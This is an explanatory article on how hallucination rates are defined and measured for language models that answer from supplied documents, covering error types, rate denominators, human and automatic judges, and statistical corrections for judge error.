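# How often deployed language models fabricate when they analyse documents or answer users, and how context changes it

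## What counts as a hallucination when a model answers from documents?

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Companies use these models to answer questions about contracts, financial reports and medical records, and to reply to customers who contact a support desk. In much of this work the model receives documents along with the question, and the user expects the answer to come from those documents. Sometimes the answer instead gives a deadline that appears nowhere in the contract, or a discount that the shop never offered. This is usually called hallucination, meaning content that a model presents as true but that its source, or the world, does not support.

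Published hallucination rates range from below 1% to above 50%. Models differ, but much of that spread comes from what researchers count. Some check the answer against the document, and others check it against real-world facts. Some include refusals. The rate per claim can also be many times lower than the rate per answer for the same set of answers.

### How a model answers from supplied text

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. In practice, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model uses its context, which is all the text so far, to compute a probability for each possible next token. In the textbook's example, which limits the vocabulary to four words, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33,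 "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. In the same example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95, while very high temperatures make all four words about equally likely.

A support chatbot's context usually holds the operator's instructions, some company documents, the earlier conversation and the customer's latest question. The documents affect the answer only by changing the probability of each next word, and no step in the basic loop checks the answer against them. If the refund policy contains "30 days", "30" becomes much more likely to follow "within", but the training data contained many refund policies with other periods, and these affect the probabilities too. The model can therefore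 produce a wrong number in a sentence that reads as fluently as a correct one.

A company's documents are often too long to give the model with every question, so many systems search them first. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. Shi's 2026 University of Toronto lecture, *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gives their usual size as 200 to 300 tokens, cut with a sliding window so that neighbouring passages overlap. The software then indexes the passages. One kind of index records which words each passage contains and gives more weight to rare ones. Another stores an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a passage about "refunds" can match a question about "getting my money back".

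When a question arrives, the system converts it into the same form as the passages and scores them against it. With embeddings, the score is typically the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. This takes little computation because the passage embeddings already exist. A more accurate method feeds the question and a passage into one network together, but Jurafsky and Martin explain that running it over a whole collection for every question takes too much computation. A designer can instead use the embedding scores to pick a shortlist and the more accurate method to rerank it.

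The system then puts the best few passages into the context with the question and an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". The model writes its answer token by token, and each token depends on the passages, the instruction, the question and the answer so far. Many systems also ask for citations. The simplest way to get them is to request them in the instruction, but the model then generates them like the rest of the answer and can get them wrong. In newer agent-based versions, the system itself decides whether to search and in which collection.

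Any of these steps can fail. Splitting the document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. The search can miss the relevant passage. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) points out that a model given the right passage may still ignore it, distort it or overgeneralize from it. A customer who sees only the final answer can't tell which of these happened.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the text the model received supports every claim in it. A claim is factual if it is true, whatever that text contains. The two usually coincide, which is probably why people often use the words interchangeably.

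An answer can be faithful to a document and still be false if the document is wrong. Suppose a shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 in March, but nobody updated its help page. A chatbot that relies on the page and tells a customer "You have 60 days" is faithful but wrong. The customer has a real grievance, but a better model would not have helped because the page itself needs to be corrected.

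The reverse case, a true statement that the document lacks, is harder to judge. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about the race for mayor of London that never mentions the year of the election. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. They were willing to accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. That seems reasonable for a news summary, but much less so in finance, where Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *K-FinHallu* that information dates quickly and conclusions have to come from authoritative evidence, not from what a model retains from training. A reader who checks an unsupported figure against the document will not find it, and so cannot tell from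 the document whether it is correct.

Researchers also disagree about which of the two standards defines "hallucination". Jurafsky and Martin's textbook defines it as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factuality as a separate problem. In one *HalluLens* example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This is a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition but not under the textbook's. In another, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, after Paris has already held the Games. This is a hallucination under the textbook's definition but not under that of *HalluLens*,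 because the answer is consistent with the training data.

Separating faithfulness from factuality is useful in practice because a checker needs only the document to test faithfulness, while testing factuality requires an outside authority on what is true. Bang and colleagues note that such an authority can be hard to define and even controversial. Most measurements of document-based systems therefore measure faithfulness, and a good score does not show that the documents themselves are accurate.

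### The kinds of error, worked through on a refund policy

Take a shop with this policy:

> Customers may return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. Refunds go to the original payment method within 10 business days. Sale items qualify for exchange only.

A customer writes that she hasn't worn a full-price jacket that arrived exactly two weeks ago, and asks whether she can get her money back. A faithful answer is that she can if she returns it within 30 days of delivery, and that the refund will go to her original payment method within 10 business days. The answer could add that she has 16 days left. The policy doesn't state that number, but it follows from the 30-day limit and the delivery date, and Maynez and colleagues' definition of hallucination explicitly excludes paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document.

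Cho and colleagues sort errors first by whether the context contains enough information to answer the question. Here it does, and four kinds of error are possible. The fifth requires a question whose answer isn't in the policy, for example, if the customer then asks who pays the return postage.

| Error | The customer asks about | The chatbot's answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A refund | "Yes, you have 60 days from delivery to return it." | The policy allows 30 days. |
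| Unsupported addition | A refund | "Yes, within 30 days of delivery. We will email you a prepaid label." | The policy has nothing about labels. |
| Irrelevant answer | A refund | "Sale items qualify for exchange only." | This matches the policy, but the jacket was not on sale. |
| False refusal | A refund | "I have no information about refunds." | The first sentence of the policy answers the question. |
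| False acceptance | Return postage | "Return postage is free." | The policy has nothing about postage. |

The model should abstain from answering the postage question by telling the customer that the policy doesn't cover it and, ideally, where to ask. "Return postage is free" would be a fabrication, because the model would be inventing a specific answer that the source doesn't contain.

The prepaid label and the free postage are nearly the same invention, but the model produces them in response to different questions. It adds the prepaid label to an answer that the policy supports, whereas the free postage is the whole answer. Either could be true, since many shops pay for returns, but annotators usually mark such answers as errors anyway. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces one such annotation, for an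 answer that described how to make sesame milk. The annotator wrote that the statement "might be correct" but that the passages did not directly contain the method.

Irrelevant answers and false refusals do not fit the definition of hallucination well, although Cho and colleagues count all five types as hallucinations. The irrelevant answer in the table contains nothing untrue or unsupported, and the refusal makes a false claim only about what information the chatbot has. An evaluator who looks only for unsupported claims about returns and refunds would record neither. This choice can reverse a ranking, because a chatbot that declines every question gets a perfect score on unsupported claims even though it is useless. A low rate of false acceptance therefore means little without the rate of false refusal.

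Older papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but the definitions vary. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material that isn't there. By that definition, the 60 days would be intrinsic and the prepaid label extrinsic. Bang and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for conflicts with the training data, and Cho and colleagues count unsupported additions as intrinsic errors, so the category of the prepaid label depends on the paper. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. The plain names in the table avoid this ambiguity.

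### What the rate is a share of

After a person or an automatic judge has labelled the errors, calculating an error rate still requires a denominator. The smallest unit in common use is the claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) describes a claim as a minimal factual statement that a checker can verify independently. The faithful answer about the jacket contains four claims: a full refund is available, the limit is 30 days from delivery, the money goes to the original payment method, and it arrives within 10 business days. If the chatbot gets only the limit wrong, one claim in four is wrong.

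The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported or wrong. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim, so the jacket answer counts as a bad answer. Das and colleagues also use strict versions of both rates that count only contradictions, so the claim about 60 days would raise them but the claim about a prepaid label would not.

Even the claim-level rate depends on whether an evaluator pools all the claims or calculates a rate for each answer and then averages those rates. Suppose one answer has 2 claims with 1 wrong, and another has 18 claims with none wrong. Pooling gives 1 in 20, or 5%, while averaging 50% and 0% gives 25%.

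The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent. An answer with ten claims is then entirely right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so about 18% of such answers contain an error. In general, with a claim-level error rate p and n claims per answer, the answer-level rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the same 2%, it is about 10% for answers with five claims and 33% for answers with twenty.

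Real errors cluster rather than occurring independently, for at least three reasons. The model reads its own earlier output as part of the context, so a wrong statement near the start makes further statements that agree with it more likely. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) describes this as a snowball effect. A failed search also leaves every claim that relied on the missing passage without support. Finally, some questions are harder than others.

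When errors cluster, a given claim-level rate produces a lower answer-level rate, because the same errors fall in fewer answers. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong overall and each answer has ten claims, but 90% of the questions are easy, with 0.5% of claims wrong, and 10% are hard, with 15.5% wrong. About 5% of the easy answers and 81% of the hard ones then contain an error. That is 12.5% of all answers, compared with 18% if every question were equally hard. In 1,000 such answers, 200 of the 10,000 claims are wrong, so the share of answers with an error can range from 2%, if the errors fill 20 whole answers, to 20%, if no answer has more than one. A published claim-level rate therefore does not determine the answer-level rate, even when the length of the answers is known.

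Some evaluators measure the share of conversations that contain at least one bad answer. If a conversation has five answers of ten claims each, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%. Clustering lowers this figure, since a chatbot that has wrongly told a customer "60 days" will often repeat it. Operators who work from their own logs must also decide whether to count replies that make no factual claim, such as greetings and requests for an order number. Support conversations contain many of these, and including them in the denominator lowers the rate.

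The remaining denominator is the probe question, a test question about something the documents do not contain, such as the postage question. Any specific answer to it is a fabrication. A rate per probe question measures how often a model invents an answer when it should abstain. Estimating the rate in ordinary use also requires knowing how often users ask such questions. If a chatbot fabricates on 30% of probe questions, and 5% of customers' real questions fall outside the documents, fabrications of this kind would affect about 1.5% of all questions. If 20% fall outside, the figure is 6%. Both estimates assume that the model fabricates about as often on real unanswerable questions as on the testers' questions.

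## How do evaluators check whether an answer is supported by its source?

Every faithfulness rate comes from comparing answers with their sources. People can do this by reading both texts, but an evaluation may cover thousands of answers, so evaluators often use a model instead. Some evaluators make the comparison easier by generating the documents from a known database, so they have the right answers in advance.

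### Human annotation

The most direct method is for a person to read the source and the answer and mark each span, or stretch of text, that the source does not support. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *RAGTruth*. They gave six models three kinds of task: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from a database record and customer reviews, and summarising news articles. Their annotators sorted the unsupported spans into four types. The table illustrates each type with the refund policy from the previous section, which gives customers 30 days to return unused items.

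| Type | What the span does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly contradicts the source | "You have 60 days." |
| Subtle conflict | Shifts the meaning, often by swapping a word | "You can return unopened items" (the policy has "unused") |
| Evident baseless information | Adds an invented detail | "We will email you a prepaid label." |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inference, an opinion or a common assumption | "Returns are quick and easy." |

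The collection contains 17,790 responses with 14,289 marked spans, and 43.1% of the responses have at least one. The share is 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for the business descriptions, where models often mishandled the database records. Some of these errors depend on the labelling rules. Annotators counted a hallucination if a record left a field such as outdoor seating empty and the model wrote that there was none. They also counted details that might be true but were missing from the source, such as a restaurant accepting credit cards. Niu and colleagues tagged both groups separately, so other researchers can exclude them and get a lower rate.

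Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reanalysed 5,767 of RAGTruth's question-answering responses and counted a response as hallucinated if it had any marked span. By that measure, 1,706 responses (29.6%) were hallucinated. The rate was 4.4% for GPT-4, 8.1% for GPT-3.5, 32.4% for Llama-2-70B, about 40% for both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. All six models date from 2023, so these rates are out of date, but researchers still use the labels to train and test automatic checkers. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG test set with human labels fine enough to evaluate a checker token by token.

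Human annotators also miss errors. Two people labelled each RAGTruth response, and their agreement was 91.8% for whole responses but only 78.8% for spans. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other annotators rechecked 408 of the responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then used a model to check 2,675 responses, and it flagged 1,546 where its judgement differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers reviewed each flagged response and found errors in 676 responses that the original annotators had left unmarked. In one, the source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response read "100 passengers and 5 crew".

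That is clearly a mistake, but other additions are debatable. One source described a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the model's answer described it as a "common route". Yu and colleagues count this as an unsupported generalisation, the most common type among the spans they added. So the higher counts probably reflect a stricter standard as well as overlooked errors.

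Labelling whole sentences avoids arguments over where a span begins and ends, though annotators can still disagree about the label. Annotators for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gave each sentence one of four labels, including "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned". After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time, which is a good reason to take a majority vote.

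### Splitting the answer into claims

Marking the errors in an answer does not produce a claim-level rate, because nobody has counted the claims without errors. Claim decomposition provides that count. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe a version that uses two prompts. The first gives a model the question and the answer and asks it to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. The second gives it the source and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and then a yes or no on whether the source supports each one. This is a test of entailment: a source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. The score is

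faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

and the claim-level hallucination rate is 1 minus the faithfulness.

Suppose the customer with the unworn, full-price jacket mentions that she paid by card, and the chatbot replies:

> You can return the jacket for a full refund within 30 days of delivery. Because you paid by card, the refund will take up to 10 business days. We will email you a prepaid label.

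Most readers would probably find four claims here. The checker has the policy and the customer's messages as evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| She can return the jacket for a full refund. | The policy, and her description of the jacket | Yes |
| The limit is 30 days from delivery. | The policy | Yes |
| Because she paid by card, the refund takes up to 10 business days. | The policy gives 10 days for every refund, however the customer paid | No |
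| The shop will email a prepaid label. | None | No |

Faithfulness is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The claim about the card is hard to split, however. If the model splits it at the comma, the two parts are "she paid by card", which the customer said herself, and "the refund takes up to 10 business days", which is in the policy. Both are supported, so the score rises to 4 out of 5, or 80%, even though the invented reason is never checked. If the model also keeps the causal link as a separate claim, the score is 4 out of 6, or 67%. To avoid losing such links, the model in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before it writes the claims.

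Splitting an answer into claims also has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim for each state but also yields "California exists". Magomere and colleagues compared several splitters across six test settings and found averages from 1.66 to 22.92 claims per input, with their own method at 8.14. The splitter with the highest count produced trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Such claims nearly always pass, so they lower the measured error rate. If an answer contains one unsupported claim, the error rate is about 12% when the answer is split into 8 claims and about 4% when it is split into 23. Claim-level rates are therefore comparable only if the same method split the answers.

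Evaluators also have to decide which statements not to check. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can lower a model's score unfairly. Metropolitansky and Larson drop any ambiguous sentence that the context does not clarify. One of their examples is a sentence crediting AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B", which could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. Dropping such a sentence avoids guessing its meaning, but any error in it goes uncounted.

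Current models seem to report an answer's content accurately when they split it into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 machine-written claims from 15 responses. They found 1 that misstated the response and 13 that a reader could not understand without the surrounding text. They also found that 3 claims were missing. The main problem with splitting is the level of detail.

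Entailment is hardest to test when the evidence is spread across several places. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a chatbot tells a user that verified new users can get a one-time, seven-day extension of a free trial. The help page supports this only if the checker combines three sentences: one limits the extension to the free trial, one limits it to verified new users, and one sets its length. A checker that takes two neighbouring sentences at a time never has all the evidence and rejects the correct claim, but one that takes a long source all at once may miss a small contradiction. Yu and colleagues therefore test each claim against short overlapping sections and then against the full text. With GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, this cost about one US cent per answer.

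Splitting a text into small claims does not always make it easier to check accurately. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results when each small claim came with its own matching evidence and reliable labels. With coarse evidence or noisy labels, splitting could make no difference or make results worse.

### Small trained classifiers

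Evaluators can also use a small model trained only for this job. It is trained on pairs of sources and texts, each labelled for whether the source supports the text. Given a new pair, the model returns a score, usually between 0 and 1.

One widely used example is HHEM, from the company Vectara. Yu and colleagues give it the full source and the full answer in a single call and, as Vectara recommends, count a score below 0.5 as a hallucination. They illustrate this with a five-claim answer about the free trial, in which two claims contradict the help page and a third has no support. The answer scores 0.32, so it counts as a hallucination, but the score doesn't show which claims are wrong. A hallucination rate from such a classifier also depends on the threshold, since a threshold of 0.3 would have passed this answer.

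MiniCheck tests one claim at a time, so evaluators can combine it with a splitter. Magomere and colleagues use a version with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This version gives each claim a probability of being supported. On their sentence-level tests, they accept a passage only if all its claims pass. They had trained their splitter to produce claims of the size MiniCheck handles best, and results were worse when they replaced MiniCheck with another classifier.

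*LettuceDetect* (2025) labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, so it can highlight the words that lack support. Its developers trained it on the error spans marked in RAGTruth, without distinguishing between the four error types. The original annotators missed many errors, so the model was trained to pass some text that it should have flagged.

All these classifiers must learn more than whether two texts look alike. Shen tested a much simpler method, using embeddings to measure how closely each sentence of an answer resembled the retrieved passages. One GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got the highest possible score because its wording closely followed the passages, but the RAGTruth annotators had marked it as a hallucination. Similarly, changing "30 days" to "60 days" makes a sentence unsupported but leaves it almost identical to its source.

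### Large models as judges

A general-purpose large model can check answers without special training if the evaluator gives it a rubric, or written scoring instructions. Such models can follow more detailed definitions than a small classifier can. Metropolitansky and Larson tested both on 80 claims, asking whether each claim followed from the sentence it came from. The large model's answers differed from the researchers' on 5 claims, and the small classifier's differed on 12 or 32, depending on its settings.

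The wording of the rubric matters. Es and colleagues tried one that defined faithfulness, instructed the model to penalise any claim that did not follow from the context, and requested a score from 0 to 10. It did not define what a 7 meant or specify whether one serious error should lower the score more than three small ones. When GPT-3.5 used this rubric in 2023 to pick the more faithful of two answers, it agreed with human annotators 72% of the time, compared with 95% when it checked claim by claim.

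Asking for labels instead of points leaves less to the judge. For the refund chatbot, such a rubric might read:

- Use only the policy and the conversation as evidence, even if you know from elsewhere that a statement is true.
- Label each factual sentence as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and quote the passage that decides it.
- Accept paraphrases and simple arithmetic.
- Skip greetings and questions.
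- Mark the whole answer as unfaithful if any sentence is contradicted or not mentioned.

Each instruction can change the measured fabrication rate. A judge that isn't told to allow arithmetic might reject "you have 16 days left" because the number 16 appears nowhere in the policy. It might also accept a true statement that the policy doesn't contain, unless it is told not to use outside knowledge.

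A judge can also mark hallucinated spans, as human annotators do. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B as the judge to extend RAGTruth to three newer models. The judge received the source, the response and an instruction to label any hallucinated statements. The researchers checked a sample and found that it rarely missed a clear hallucination but often flagged text that was fine, especially in answers written as lists, so its hallucination rates are probably too high. Other judges err in other ways, and a rate means little until someone has compared the judge's labels with careful human ones.

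### Citation checks

When an answer cites its sources, an evaluator can test each claim against only the passages it cites. The usual measures are

citation recall = claims that their cited passages support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose a chatbot gives the jacket customer an answer with four claims, and each sentence of the policy counts as a separate passage. The chatbot cites the policy's first sentence for the full refund and nothing for the 30-day limit. For each of the other two claims, the payment method and the 10 business days, it cites the second sentence, which is correct, and also the third, which is about sale items. The citations support three of the four claims, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations are useful, so precision is 60%. Faithfulness is still 100%, because the policy supports all four claims.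 Low citation scores can therefore mean the answer is hard to verify, even though nothing in it is invented.

These terms also vary between papers. In *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), precision measures whether a claim's citations support it, which is close to recall in the definitions above. Citation checks use the same entailment test as the other methods, so a judge that misreads a passage will also misjudge the citation. A citation to a document that does not exist is easier to catch because software can compare it with the list of documents the model received.

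### Omissions and empty answers

All of these methods check only what an answer says, so they miss what it leaves out. Suppose another customer wants to return a jacket she bought on sale, and the chatbot replies, "Customers may return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." The reply repeats the policy's first sentence word for word, so an annotator has nothing to mark, every claim passes, and a citation to that sentence would be correct. But the reply omits the rule that sale items can only be exchanged, so the customer will expect a refund she cannot get.

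*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) treats faithfulness as the precision of an answer's statements and uses recall for correctness. Completeness is a form of recall:

completeness = required facts that the answer includes ÷ all required facts

Someone first has to decide which facts each question requires, which takes much more work than running a faithfulness check. Es and colleagues avoid this work by scoring relevance separately. A model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the score uses embeddings to compare them with the real question. This can penalise an obviously partial answer, but probably not the reply about the sale jacket, which looks like a complete answer to a question about returns.

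A chatbot that declines every question has an answer-level hallucination rate of 0%. Its faithfulness is undefined (0 ÷ 0), and software that records this as a perfect score or skips the question does not penalize the chatbot for declining.

Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *FATHOMS-RAG*, measure completeness alongside hallucination. They wrote 93 questions about eight research papers and listed the phrases that a full answer to each must contain. The correctness score is the share of those phrases that appear in the answer. Abstentions never count as hallucinations, so a system that declined all 93 questions would score 0 for both hallucination and correctness. Any other response counts as a hallucination if it lacks even one required phrase. If a question asks for three colours, an answer that gives only two of them is a hallucination by this rule, even though nothing in it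 is false or unsupported.

Reporting the two measures separately is clearer. Suppose three chatbots each receive 100 questions. The first answers all of them and makes an unsupported claim in 10 answers. The second answers only the 20 easiest and makes an unsupported claim in 1 answer. The third declines every question. Their hallucination rates across all 100 questions are 10%, 1% and 0%. If every answer without an unsupported claim is complete, the chatbots give 90, 19 and 0 full and faithful answers.

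## How far can automatic judges of faithfulness be trusted?

Most published hallucination rates come from automatic judges, which are either large models or small classifiers. These judges pass some unsupported answers and flag some faithful ones. When hallucinations are rare, a few false alarms per hundred faithful answers can outnumber the real hallucinations, so a published rate of a few percent may consist mostly of the judge's false alarms.

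### What judge error does to a rate

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of faithful answers that it passes. The rate it reports is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

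This correction dates from 1978 and is best known from medicine, where it is used to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of a chatbot's answers. The true hallucination rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 32 of the 40 hallucinated ones and 48 of the 960 faithful ones, so most of the flagged answers are faithful.

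If the specificity is 0.92 instead, the corrected rate is zero, because the judge would wrongly flag 8% of answers even from a chatbot that never hallucinates. If the specificity is 1, the corrected rate is 10%. An observed rate of 8% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on where the specificity falls between 0.92 and 1, and most evaluations don't report it.

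A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 overestimates true hallucination rates below 20% and underestimates those above it. It also makes models look more alike. Chatbots with true rates of 2% and 4% would appear to have rates of about 6.5% and 8%, so halving the number of hallucinations would look like a minor improvement.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a small sample of the answers that the judge has also labelled. If they label 200 random answers and the true rate is 4%, they will find about 8 hallucinated answers and 192 faithful ones. The evaluator calculates sensitivity from the 8 and specificity from the 192. Both estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval has to reflect that. Lee and colleagues use this variance for the corrected rate:

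variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

Here r is the observed rate among n judged answers, t is the corrected rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of answers that people have labelled faithful and hallucinated. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of t. When t is small, t² is tiny and (1 − t)² is close to 1, so most of the uncertainty comes from specificity. An evaluator who expects a low rate should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on faithful answers.

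Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's overall rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It subtracts the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate in the labelled sample. If the judge flags 16 of the 200 answers and people flag 8, the judge overcounts by 4 percentage points, so an overall rate of 8% becomes 4%. A tuned version starts from the human rate and makes only a fraction of the adjustment implied by the judge's labels, using a smaller fraction when the judge is less informative.

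In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than the correction formula, and that its tuned version is the most precise. If the judge labels 10,000 answers and people label 200 random ones, the paper's variance formulas give the following margins for the 4% chatbot. The margins are rough because the human sample contains so few hallucinations.

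| Method | 95% margin around 4% |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.3 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | ±2.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it, and even with 10,000 machine labels, the best method narrows the margin of error by less than half a point. A judge helps more when it is more accurate or when errors are more common. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with an unlimited supply of judged answers, a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 lets their correction beat human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 0.90, the range shrinks to between 17% and 83%. They also tested seven judges, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate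 enough to beat human labels. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier preference benchmark.

Leaving the judge uncorrected can be much worse. Chen and colleagues also used preference data, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison and 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true value. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was one of the judges in those three. Tuned prediction-powered intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as they should. The correction formula's intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful.

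The correction formula does have one advantage when evaluators reuse a labelled sample for later models, as they often do. If those models hallucinate at different rates, Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased, while the formula stays accurate as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change.

That condition often fails. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) used one model's human-labelled answers from RAGTruth to estimate a classifier's error rates, then used those rates to correct its estimates of how often the other five models hallucinated. For question answering, the correction cut the average error from 14.4 points to 7.2. For the other three kinds of material it made the estimates worse, and for one set of news summaries the error rose from 3.9 points to 15.3. When the error rates came from GPT-3.5's answers, the error on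 those summaries reached 65.6 points, because GPT-3.5 hallucinated least and its answers contained too few hallucinations to estimate how often the classifier catches one. Adjusting the classifier's threshold instead, until its hallucination rate matched the human-labelled rate, reduced the average error for all four kinds of material.

### Tests with planted errors

Planting errors is the easiest way to get a labelled test set. Cho and colleagues built K-FinHallu, a set of 808 multi-turn dialogues, from Korean financial documents. Half of the dialogues contain one hallucination. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash planted many of the hallucinations by making small edits to a correct answer, such as changing a number or replacing "credit loan" with "mortgage loan". To create false acceptances, the researchers swapped the supporting passages for similar ones that lacked the answer. Human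 annotators then reviewed every planted error.

The table shows how well several models detected hallucinated answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Specificity can be calculated from the other figures because exactly half the dialogues are faithful.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
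| Kanana-2-30B | 53% | 52% | 87% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 52% | 96% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 91% | 61% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 88% | 78% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 91% | 80% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 84% | 89% |

Llama-3.1-8B catches nearly every hallucination, but only because it flags almost everything. Its accuracy is barely above the 50% that guessing would give.

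The high precision of the best judges depends on half the answers being wrong. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same sensitivity and specificity on a chatbot that gave wrong answers 4% of the time, it would flag about 14% of answers, more than three times the true rate, and three in four of those flags would be false alarms. It could still help choose which answers a person should read.

In a second test, judges had particular trouble telling false refusals from proper abstentions. GPT-5 recognised 90% of the false refusals but only 35% of the proper abstentions. Several open models had the opposite problem. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 recognised 94% of the proper abstentions but none of the false refusals, apparently because it classed nearly every refusal as proper. The test included only about 50 dialogues of each kind, but the differences are large. With GPT-5 as the judge,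 a chatbot could score worse for correctly saying it doesn't know.

Cho and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar dialogues with explanations, and it scored 90% overall on this second test, compared with 86% for GPT-5. But its training data contained the same kinds of planted error as the test, so it may do less well on errors that arise naturally.

Judges probably perform differently on the errors models make when answering freely than on the errors planted in K-FinHallu. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the questions from the 404 faithful dialogues. A judge and a keyword search counted 282 of the 808 answers as hallucinations, and 247 of those were false refusals or false acceptances. Only 91 of the 404 planted errors are of these two types, so K-FinHallu mostly tests whether judges can spot altered content, which was a small part of what went wrong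 in the free answers.

How many errors a judge catches also depends on which model planted them. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant answers planted by GPT-4o but only 41% of those planted by Gemini. GPT-4o's answers tended to change the subject, which is easy to notice, while Gemini's used nearby facts from the same document, such as a regulation's effective date in reply to a question about when monitoring starts.

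### Tests with natural errors

Other benchmarks use errors that models made on their own, with labels from human annotators. They usually report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%.

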